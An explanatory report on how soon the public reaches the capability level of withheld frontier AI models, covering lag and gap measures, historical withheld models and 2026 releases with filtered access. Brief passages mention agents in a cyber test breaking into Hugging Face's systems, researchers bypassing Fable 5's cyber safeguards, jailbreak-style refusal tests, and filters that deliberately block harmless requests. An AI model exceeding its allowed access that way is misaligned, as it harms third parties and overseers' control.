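# Whether and When the Public Reaches the Level of a Restricted Frontier Model

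## What is the difference between reaching a restricted model's level and having the strongest model?

A frontier model is one of the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given date. Companies usually sell access to their frontier models through a chatbot or an interface that other software can call. A restricted frontier model is one that a company or government keeps from the general public. The leading example is Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, its developer, the US company Anthropic, gave it only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, because criminals could use its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws to do serious damage.

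Predicting that the public will later be able to use a model as strong as one now withheld is different from predicting that the public will always be able to use the strongest model in existence. People probably confuse the two because, on the day a developer withholds its best model, that model is the strongest in existence. A year later it no longer is, because the developer and its rivals have built something stronger.

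### Two definitions and a worked example

Assume for now that a single number can express a model's strength. Let *F*(*t*) be the strength of the strongest model anywhere at time *t*, and *P*(*t*) the strength of the strongest model the public can use at that time. Suppose the developer of the strongest model at time *t*₀ withholds it from the public.

- **Level access** to that model means that *P*(*t*₁) ≥ *F*(*t*₀) for some later date *t*₁.
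- **Frontier access** means that *P*(*t*) = *F*(*t*) at every date *t* in the period of interest.

Level access means that the public has a model at least as strong as a particular restricted model, with no deadline for getting it. Frontier access means that the public has the strongest model that exists at the time, so the standard rises whenever anyone trains a better one. Frontier access implies level access as long as the frontier does not fall, because today's best model is then at least as strong as last year's. But if a public model later matches Mythos Preview, that is no evidence that the public has the best model at that time.

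In this invented example, the frontier is at 100 in month zero and rises one point a month. The table compares it over a year with three possible paths for the public's level.

| Month | Frontier | Public six points behind | Public stalled at 98 | Public with immediate release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 94 | 94 | 100 |
| 4 | 104 | 98 | 98 | 104 |
| 6 | 106 | 100 | 98 | 106 |
| 12 | 112 | 106 | 98 | 112 |

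The public that trails by six points reaches 100 in month six. It then has a model as strong as the one the developer withheld at the start, so the forecast of level access has come true. But the frontier is at 106 by then, and the forecast of frontier access remains false however far the table is extended, because the public is always six points behind.

Both forecasts fail for the stalled public. It reaches 98 in month four and stops there, perhaps because a law forbids anything stronger, and never reaches 100. Level access is always access to a particular level, so even this public has it for 98, which was the frontier's level two months before the table begins.

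In the last column, developers release every model on the day they finish it, so the public both reaches the restricted model's level and has the strongest model. Real developers test a model in-house first, and if models improve by one point a month, a month of testing opens a one-point gap. Under a strict definition, the public therefore almost never has frontier access, and a usable forecast of it needs a tolerance, such as "within two points".

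The pace in the table is close to the observed one. The research group Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024 on a scale that combines many tests of AI models. The middle case also resembles what some observers expect. In *Cut Off*, the policy writer Leicht argues that abilities at the level of Mythos may be very cheap within a year, but that this will not make a "Mythos 2" cheaper than Mythos was. In Leicht's scenario, everyone gets unrestricted use of a model only after its successor has started through the same sequence of government review, trusted defenders and approved firms. With each generation, the public would reach the restricted model's level but still not have the strongest model.

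The table does not show that *P*(*t*) can fall. Anthropic began selling a Mythos-class model to the public in June 2026, then suspended access and later restored it. The definition of level access requires only some date *t*₁, so a forecaster who cares about lasting access has to specify that.

### Lag and gap

There are two ways to measure how far the public is behind the frontier. The lag is the time between the first model at a given level and the first public model at that level. The gap is the difference in score between the strongest model and the strongest public model on the same date. On a graph of those two scores over time, the lag is the horizontal distance between the curves and the gap is the vertical distance.

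In the middle column of the table, the public's lag is six months and its gap is six points. The two numbers match only because the frontier advances one point a month. If it advanced two points a month, a public that stayed six months behind would have a gap of 12 points. When progress is steady, the gap equals the lag multiplied by the pace, so if the frontier speeds up, the gap can grow even though the lag stays the same.

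The stalled public raises a different problem. Its gap grows from six points in month four to 14 in month 12, but its lag at level 100 is undefined because no public model ever reaches that level. We can still measure a lag by looking back from month 12. The frontier was at the public's month-12 level two months before the start, so the public is 14 months behind.

*How far behind are open models?* raises the same difficulty with a real pair of models. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed a certain threshold in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, crossed it 4.3 months later. It is unclear whether 4.3 months was the lag when o1-preview came out or when R1 caught up. While a developer is withholding a stronger model, we can only measure how long ago the best models reached the level that public models have now. The lag at the withheld model's own level can only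 be forecast until a public model reaches it.

Both measures also require *F*(*t*), which outsiders often do not know. A developer's internal frontier is its strongest model, released or not. Epoch AI warns that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so comparing published scores may understate the true distance. The public can seem to have frontier access when a better model exists but has not been announced.

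### Four meanings of "public access"

So far *P*(*t*) has stood for "the strongest model the public can use", but people mean at least four things by "use".

A safeguarded release is general access through the developer's own service, with filters that block or reroute some requests. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic put on general sale in June 2026, works this way. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the restricted successor to Mythos Preview. Separate AI systems check the traffic, and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 replies instead when they detect a request that concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or that looks like an attempt to train a rival model on the answers. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic says Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in the rest.

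That makes Fable 5 hard to classify under the definition, because whether the public "has Mythos" depends on the work. A web developer who pays for Fable 5 gets a Mythos-class model, but a biologist who pays the same price gets Opus 4.8 for most biology questions. In tests where nobody tried to get around them, the filters kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, the kind that led to the restriction.

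Vetted access is access limited to people or organisations that the developer or a government has approved. Such a group received Mythos 5 with its cyber filters lifted, and Anthropic planned a similar programme for selected biologists. Vetted access does not count as public here, however many users are approved, because an outsider cannot get it just by paying.

An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers set by training, anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer can no longer monitor users or recall the model, and a skilled user can remove the safeguards. But the weights are of little use without suitable hardware and people who can run them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical model of release policies, accounts for this by separating the date the weights are released from the date a given user can use them effectively. Commey assumes that a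 user gains the ability when they get the released weights working or obtain an adequate substitute another way, such as from a competitor's release, whichever happens first. Two groups can therefore gain the same ability at different times from one release.

Last, "public access" can mean a model that people can afford to run. At launch, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), less than half the price of Mythos Preview. That is affordable for a software firm, but less so for a hobbyist who wants the model to work all day. In a stricter sense, it means a model that runs on a home computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year.

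Each of these meanings has its own curve *P*(*t*), and so its own lag. If one forecaster means the safeguarded release and another means downloadable weights, they can disagree for a long time without either being wrong about the facts.

### What the scores measure

The single number for strength was a convenience, and it needs a real counterpart. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, for example a few hundred science questions scored by the share of correct answers. Any one benchmark wears out: once the best models score close to 100%, it can no longer rank them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by merging many benchmarks into one score per model. Its method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles the way examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. In the version that Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes, each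 model *m* has a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and the expected score is

score(*m*, *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how fast the score rises from there. The benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model with an ECI of 150 should get 72% on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope, and 59% on WeirdML. A statistical procedure finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives totals of 59 benchmarks and 264 models. The ECI scale has arbitrary units and no maximum, so an ECI score is meaningful only in comparison with another. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150.

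The ECI is roughly an average, so it can hide differences between a model's abilities in different fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the abilities of current systems "jagged" because leading models manage some very hard tasks and fail at simpler ones. Epoch AI therefore also publishes indices for single fields. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall has caught up with a frontier of 160 in mathematics but not in general. A highly specialised model may get a low general score despite great skill in its own field, which matters if that skill is the reason for withholding it. There is also some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to well-known benchmarks than other developers do, which would make those models look closer to the frontier than they are.

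### What a forecast has to state

A forecast of level access can be checked only if it specifies a level, a measure, a form of access and a date. One loose prediction, made in April 2026, was that "the public will get Mythos within the year". Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Anthropic launched Fable 5 less than three months after withholding Mythos Preview. The launch fulfilled the prediction if it meant general office and programming work through a safeguarded release, but not if it meant unfiltered help with cyberattacks or downloadable weights.

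Whether a public model has reached a restricted model's level can depend solely on how that level is measured. Commey defines an adequate substitute only for a specified capability and time horizon, since one model may replace another for finding software flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion unaided. Test conditions also affect the comparison. Epoch AI attributed differences between its own scores and other testers' scores on the same benchmark to evaluation settings, which testers often don't report. The result also depends on the rule for calling two models equal. Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models trailed by four months in early 2026 rises to six months if a statistical tie no longer counts as catching up.

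A model's score can also change after its release, because Epoch refits the whole index as new results come in. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April 2026, had an ECI of 159.4 in the data behind Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis and 161.7 in the September data. A bet that it would reach 160 would therefore have lost in May but won in September. It is safer to define the level by naming a model than by giving a score, and to compare both models on the same edition of the index.

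A checkable forecast of level access might be that by 31 December 2027, anyone will be able to download a model that solves at least as many tasks in a named cyberattack test as Claude Mythos Preview did, with the same number of attempts and the same budget. A forecast of frontier access would cover a period instead of a single date, for example that on every day of 2027, the strongest model on general sale will score within two ECI points of the strongest model anywhere. A person can consistently think the first forecast very likely and the second very unlikely. The second is also much harder to settle because it depends on models that their developers may not have disclosed.

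## What became of models that developers first held back?

AI developers have held back models since at least 2019, and in every well-known case the public could later use a model of about the same strength. Sometimes outsiders built an equivalent, and sometimes the developer released its own model. The wait ranged from about two weeks to a year and a half. In 2026, however, the models the public got had the general ability of the withheld ones but lacked the skills that had most worried the developers.

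### Four cases before 2026

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, on 14 February 2019. It withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (weights), because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published a version less than a tenth of that size, followed by larger ones in May and August, and watched for misuse between releases. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released their own model of the full size on 22 August, 189 days after the announcement and before OpenAI released the full GPT-2. Training it took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

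OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The release added little to what was already public. When researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's texts, those from the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version OpenAI had released in August.

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights. From 11 June 2020 it let selected applicants use the model through an online service, partly to earn money and partly because it could then cut off anyone who misused it. Others joined a waitlist, which OpenAI ended on 18 November 2021 for developers in the countries it served. Meanwhile, the volunteer group EleutherAI released downloadable substitutes, one with 6 billion parameters in June 2021 and one with 20 billion in February 2022, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. In July 2022 a large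 research collaboration called BigScience released BLOOM, the first model of GPT-3's size that anyone could download. People who downloaded it got roughly the frontier of two years earlier, but OpenAI was by then selling versions of GPT-3 that followed instructions much better.

The wait was shorter for image generators. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, on 6 April 2022. OpenAI gradually admitted people from a waitlist and blocked requests for violent, sexual or political images. On 22 August, 138 days after the announcement, the start-up Stability AI and its academic partners released the weights of Stable Diffusion, a roughly comparable model that ran on a good home graphics card. Users could easily switch off its filter for sexual images. OpenAI dropped its waitlist five weeks later.

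Commercial interests played a larger part with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules that bind to them. Google DeepMind built it with Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that designs drugs. The journal *Nature* published the paper on 8 May 2024 without the code, and many scientists protested. Researchers could use a free web server, but it had a daily quota, offered a limited choice of molecules and barred commercial use. The company Chai Discovery released a similar model in September. In November, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, which they reported to be as accurate as AlphaFold 3 and which anyone could use for any purpose. Google DeepMind published the AlphaFold 3 code the same month and gave the weights to academics who applied.

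In three of these four cases, outsiders matched the model before its developer made it openly available. They could build on detailed published research. The AlphaFold 3 paper, for example, described the method step by step, even though it was published without the code.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic disclosed much less about how it built Claude Mythos Preview. Its 244-page *System Card* (2026) describes the training data in a few sentences and is mostly about tests of the model's abilities and safety. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published such a document for a model it was not putting on sale.

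Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Before giving staff access, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. It had not held such a review for any earlier model.

In tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave this ability as the main reason for withholding the model. It was much less concerned about biology. It believed that the risk of catastrophe from new kinds of chemical or biological weapons would have stayed low even after a general release, although it was quite uncertain about this.

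Anthropic said that its decision to restrict Mythos Preview did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about how it will handle dangerous models. It was therefore free to choose both whether to restrict the model and when to stop. According to a plan that the software developer Simon Willison quoted in April, Anthropic did not intend to put Mythos Preview itself on general sale, but eventually wanted its users to have models of the same class. It would first develop stronger safeguards and test them on a less dangerous model. Willison thought that the security risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

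Those teams belonged to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing widely used software. Its members, which include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, maintain important software infrastructure and were allowed to use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity. Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

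### Claude Fable 5 and the filters

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing members. This was 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview and 105 days after internal use of that model began. Mythos Preview itself never went on general sale, so forecasts that it would were wrong. Forecasts that the public would get a model equally capable were right for most kinds of work. Anthropic said users would in most cases find Mythos 5 about as strong as Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, and Fable 5 matches Mythos 5 outside the filtered fields.

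Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains which cybersecurity requests these filters, called classifiers, block. They block clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as one to search a program for vulnerabilities, which either a defender or an attacker might make. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so that a user who gets slightly past the filter will usually get something harmless. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would frustrate people with legitimate questions.

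When the classifiers block a request, it goes to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice. Rerouting is less disruptive than a refusal because Opus 4.8 can handle most of the harmless questions that the classifiers catch by mistake. Anthropic also trained the stronger model to decline some dangerous requests itself, and keeps all traffic for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse.

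A developer can widen access without changing the underlying model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%. It still blocked work that has both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. So many biologists gained access to the Mythos level two months after the general public did, but virologists still had not.

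Another limit was more disputed. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Fable 5 was made to give worse answers to questions about how to build powerful AI models. This restriction is directly relevant to the catch-up because the people most likely to ask such questions include those trying to build a rival model.

Computing capacity also limited access. At launch, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its paid subscriptions only until 22 June. After that, subscribers would have to pay separately to use it until the company had enough capacity to include it again. The US government intervened before 22 June.

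### The export-control order of 12 June

The public had Fable 5 for three days. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The government used its export control powers, which allow it to restrict sensitive technology for national security. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

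The order did not bar Americans from using either model, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Its other models remained available, and customers went back to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow bypass of the model's safeguards was no reason to recall a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic said that if the government applied that standard to everyone, no frontier developer could release a new model, because nobody can yet make safeguards that are impossible to bypass. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, but it had already warned at launch that it probably could not prevent every bypass. It also accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, if the government did so through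 a transparent process set out in law.

Selected organisations regained access several days before the public did. On 26 June the government let a set of vetted US organisations resume using Mythos 5, the less restricted version. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days.

The government attached conditions when it lifted the restrictions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick added that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch".

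Anthropic also widened its cybersecurity filter and acknowledged that the wider filter would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 blocked basic biology questions and handled fewer coding tasks than before. So the public got somewhat less from Fable 5 in July than it had in June, although the underlying model was unchanged.

### The limited start of GPT-5.6

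OpenAI was preparing its own release during the same weeks. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for new frontier models. Under it, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer's trusted partners receive it.

On 26 June OpenAI opened its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 partners, each approved by the government, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). OpenAI said it was starting this way at the government's request and that it planned a general release within weeks. It also said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who could use them.

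The administration then approved a broad release, and OpenAI began the public rollout on 9 July, as Quartz reported. The limited preview had lasted 13 days, so the request delayed public access by no more than that, even if OpenAI would otherwise have opened the model to everyone on the first day.

Anthropic decided on its own to restrict Mythos Preview and ended the restriction when it judged its filters good enough. OpenAI wanted to release GPT-5.6 Sol but waited for the government's decision.

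### Astra, from the August pause to public release

OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, after an incident in July in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it secured the computers on which it trains and tests models.

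On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety policy. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI stopped all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the government of the delay (*Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

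Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported three days later that OpenAI still intended to release Astra to the public. The pause was only partial. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that in mid-August some of Astra's training and testing already met the new rules and continued, while a significant amount of other work was still waiting.

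By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one of the tests behind this decision, in which Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and combined them into an attack. When the browser opened a web page, the attack broke out of the browser's protective enclosure and ran commands on the computer itself. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its new safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release the model. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the incident at Hugging Face and the extra safety work had delayed Astra by "a certain number of weeks".

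OpenAI released Astra in stages. On 3 September it gave the model to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's cheaper paid plan, got it a day later, four weeks after the August warning. By 8 September, businesses could also get it through Amazon's cloud service, according to AWS' *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

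The extent of public access depends on what a person pays. Notebookcheck found that Plus subscribers could use Astra in OpenAI's tools for long tasks and programming, but needed the more expensive Pro plan to use it in an ordinary chat. People on the free plan did not get it, and it-daily reported that OpenAI had left open whether they ever would.

Paying customers did not get everything either, because OpenAI reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers. This group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, but OpenAI would not name them. It planned to extend access to more defenders through a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue. For everyone else, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests. In tests using prompts designed to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused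 59%. OpenAI then added classifiers and a monitor that can interrupt a task. When the monitor interrupts a task in ChatGPT, it may ask the user to review the next step, but a task running through another company's software stops.

The cyberattack results in *Path to Astra* come from the version for Daybreak Blue members, so they overstate what an ordinary subscriber can get the model to do under these limits.

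Even those members probably did not have OpenAI's best model for long. The company had held back some large training runs for future versions of Astra during the summer, but it restarted a major one on 28 August, a week before the first version reached subscribers.

### Where the split between Fable and Mythos stands

Anthropic has twice repeated the arrangement it introduced in June. On 1 September it released Claude Fable 5.1 for general sale and kept Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). It did the same with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The two versions in each pair share the same underlying model. Both 5.2 versions cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than their predecessors.

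Vetted access has become more open, however. Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos Preview. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), any organisation with a beneficial use in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply. Security teams and life scientists have separate programmes. Approved security teams can also get advanced cyber abilities on some of Anthropic's less powerful models.

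Where both versions have a published score, the difference is small. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks on which the filters intervened. For cyberattacks and protein design, Anthropic published only the Mythos score, so outsiders cannot tell from these results how far the public version falls short in the fields the restrictions cover.

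The same set of results shows how quickly the dangerous skills have spread to Anthropic's other models. Claude Opus 5.5 belongs to the product line below Fable and Mythos. With its safeguards off, it outscored the restricted Mythos 5.1 on all three of these tests:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (cyberattack scenarios) | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
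| CVE Rediscovery (finding known software flaws again) | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

Withholding only its strongest model no longer lets Anthropic contain these skills, because a less powerful model has them too. Anthropic now has to restrict types of work across several models, and the public's access to the Mythos level increasingly depends on what the filters block. Fable 5.2 may remain the best Claude model on general sale for some time, because Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models at the end of November.

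### What seven models can show

The table gives the main dates for all seven models, with a separate row for the suspension of Fable 5. When the public reached a model by more than one route, the table gives the date of the earliest route that provided roughly the model's full level.

| Model | Held back from | Level public from | Route | What stayed restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (full version) | 14 February 2019 | 22 August 2019 (189 days) | Outside replication, then OpenAI's own release in November | Nothing |
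| GPT-3 | 11 June 2020 | 18 November 2021 (525 days) | OpenAI ended its waitlist; downloadable BLOOM followed in July 2022 | GPT-3's own weights |
| DALL-E 2 | 6 April 2022 | 22 August 2022 (138 days) | Stable Diffusion, a rival with downloadable weights | DALL-E 2's own weights, and the images its filters blocked |
| AlphaFold 3 | 8 May 2024 | November 2024 (about six months) | Boltz-1, an open counterpart | Commercial use of Google DeepMind's own version |
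| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 (63 days) | Claude Fable 5, a safeguarded release of its successor | Offensive cyber work; at first, most biology and chemistry |
| Claude Fable 5 (suspended) | 12 June 2026 | 1 July 2026 (19 days) | US government lifted its order | As before, with a wider cyber filter |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 (13 days) | US government approved a broad release | Sensitive cyber requests, behind filters |
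| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | 4 September 2026 (28 days) | Safeguarded release to paying customers | Advanced cyber work; any use on the free plan |

The waits in 2026 were much shorter than the earlier ones, but this does not show that outsiders are catching up faster. Other people took 189 days to produce an equivalent of GPT-2 and 138 days to produce one of DALL-E 2. The 2026 figures measure how long developers took to build safeguards for their own models or to get the government's consent. A developer that already has a finished model can release it whenever it likes. The waits are also counted from different stages of development, since Astra's starts with a warning about a model still in preparation, while Mythos Preview's starts after Anthropic's staff had begun using the model.

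The table also has a selection problem, because it can include only models whose developers revealed that they existed. If Anthropic had never announced Mythos Preview, outsiders could not have counted it as withheld, however long the company used it. Famous models are also more likely to be listed and to attract imitators, while less famous ones are overlooked. In June 2023 Meta announced Voicebox, a speech-generating model, and said it would not release the model or its code because of the risk of misuse, but few histories of withheld models cover what happened next.

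Seven successes in seven cases would be weak evidence even without this bias. If the public had only a 65% chance of ever reaching a withheld model's level, and the cases were independent, it would still reach all seven about 5% of the time (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). The record is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about one in three. The evidence is weaker still because the cases are far from independent. OpenAI developed five of the seven models, and the three from 2026 all reached the public within three months, under the same US administration.

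Single cases can still show what is possible. Mythos Preview shows that the public can reach a restricted model's general level within about two months without getting the skill that led to the restriction. Fable 5 shows that a government can end public access to a level within hours. For offensive cyber work, users who depended on Anthropic's public service had been waiting since 7 April and were still waiting in early December. Only a rival's model or a downloadable one could have ended their wait sooner.

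## How far behind the frontier are public models, and how is that measured?

People who want a skill that a developer's filters block have to rely on open-weight models, which they can download and run themselves. Most published measurements of the public's lag compare these models with closed ones, which people can use only through a company's service. Subscribers to those services are much nearer the frontier, at least among announced models, because Anthropic releases each Fable model on the same day as its restricted Mythos counterpart.

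Estimates from 2026 put open-weight models about two to ten months behind the frontier. They differ mostly because they use different tests, different rules for calling two models equal, and different dates. The estimates that depend least on tests developers can train for put the lag at roughly six to ten months in the first half of 2026.

### Computing a lag from dates and scores

An open-weight model's lag is its release date minus the first date on which any closed model matched or exceeded its score. Calculating it requires only a list of models with their release dates and their scores on one scale. The website *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) calculates this lag from scores published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

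Epoch AI's own figures show how much the measured gap depends on the details. The table lists closed models that set records on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between August 2025 and early February 2026, and open-weight models that set open-weight records from January to April 2026. The scores are from the index's May 2026 edition.

| Release date | Model | Type | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Closed | 150.00 |
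| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Closed | 150.21 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 153.45 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Closed | 154.19 |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight | 148.22 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | Closed | 155.89 |
| 7 April 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Open-weight | 149.94 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 151.60 |

In Epoch AI's initial index scores, the first open-weight model to outscore GPT-5 was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It came out 256 days after GPT-5, so the lag at GPT-5's level was 8.4 months. GLM-5.1, from another Chinese company, Z.ai, had come out 13 days before Kimi K2.6 but fell 0.06 points short of GPT-5's level. When Epoch AI later refitted the index, GLM-5.1's score rose to 150.85, which made it the first to pass GPT-5 and shortened the lag to 243 days, or eight months.

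The lag is different when measured from Kimi K2.6's own score of 151.60. The first closed model to reach that score was Gemini 3 Pro, which came out 153 days before Kimi K2.6, so the lag was five months. Both answers are correct. They differ because the closed frontier stayed near 150 for more than three months and then rose by three points in a day, and only the lag at 150.00 includes that flat period. This is a good reason to distrust any lag based on a single pair of models.

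### How Epoch arrives at four months

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It counted the time since that date as the day's lag, then averaged the daily lags.

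ECI scores are uncertain because each rests on a limited set of test results. To measure the uncertainty, Epoch repeatedly draws a new set of results at random from the real one, with some results repeated and others left out, and refits the index each time. If the open-weight model beats the closed one in at least 5% of these redraws, Epoch doesn't count the closed model as significantly ahead and treats the open-weight model as having caught up.

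On 20 April, the day Kimi K2.6 came out, this rule could have given any of three answers:

| Closed models that Kimi K2.6 counts as matching | Last day on which one of them led | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Only those it outscored | 17 November 2025 | 154 days (5.1 months) |
| Gemini 3 Pro as well | 10 December 2025 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro as well | 4 February 2026 | 75 days (2.5 months) |

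Epoch's average of four months allows for ties of this kind. Without them it is six.

The rule favors open-weight models because one can lose to a closed model in 95% of the redraws and still count as its equal. A model with fewer test results also has a wider range of plausible scores, which makes it easier to tie with a newer model. Failing to prove that two models differ doesn't show that they are equally good, so four months is probably too short as a central estimate.

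Epoch also found an average gap of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11, which it computed from the scores themselves without any allowance for ties. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, 8 points take about seven months, and the interval corresponds to between six and nine and a half months. A four-month lag would mean a gap of less than 5 points. The conversion is rough because the frontier moves in jumps, but the result fits the six-month figure much better than the four-month one.

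### Levels that no open-weight model has reached

In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had lagged behind closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, which it rounded to three in its headline. The average gap in scores was 7 points. To calculate the lag, Epoch plotted the best closed and best open-weight scores over time, then averaged the horizontal distance between the two lines across all the score levels that both had reached.

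The average published in October 2025 left out levels that only closed models had reached, because the lag for those levels could not yet be measured. GPT-5's level was one of these. Open-weight models ended up taking about eight months to reach it, more than twice the published average. Counting ties as reaching the level would not have shortened that lag in the later edition of the index, because the best open-weight model before April 2026, Kimi K2.5, had a 90% range that ended at 149.4, below GPT-5's 150.

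This omission usually makes the lag look too short, because the longest lags are the most likely to be unfinished when someone computes the average. A hospital would make the same mistake if it measured waiting times only for patients it had already treated.

Epoch also noted an error in the opposite direction. It did not yet have enough test results to score some recent open-weight models, such as gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, so the gap at the end of the period probably looked larger than it was.

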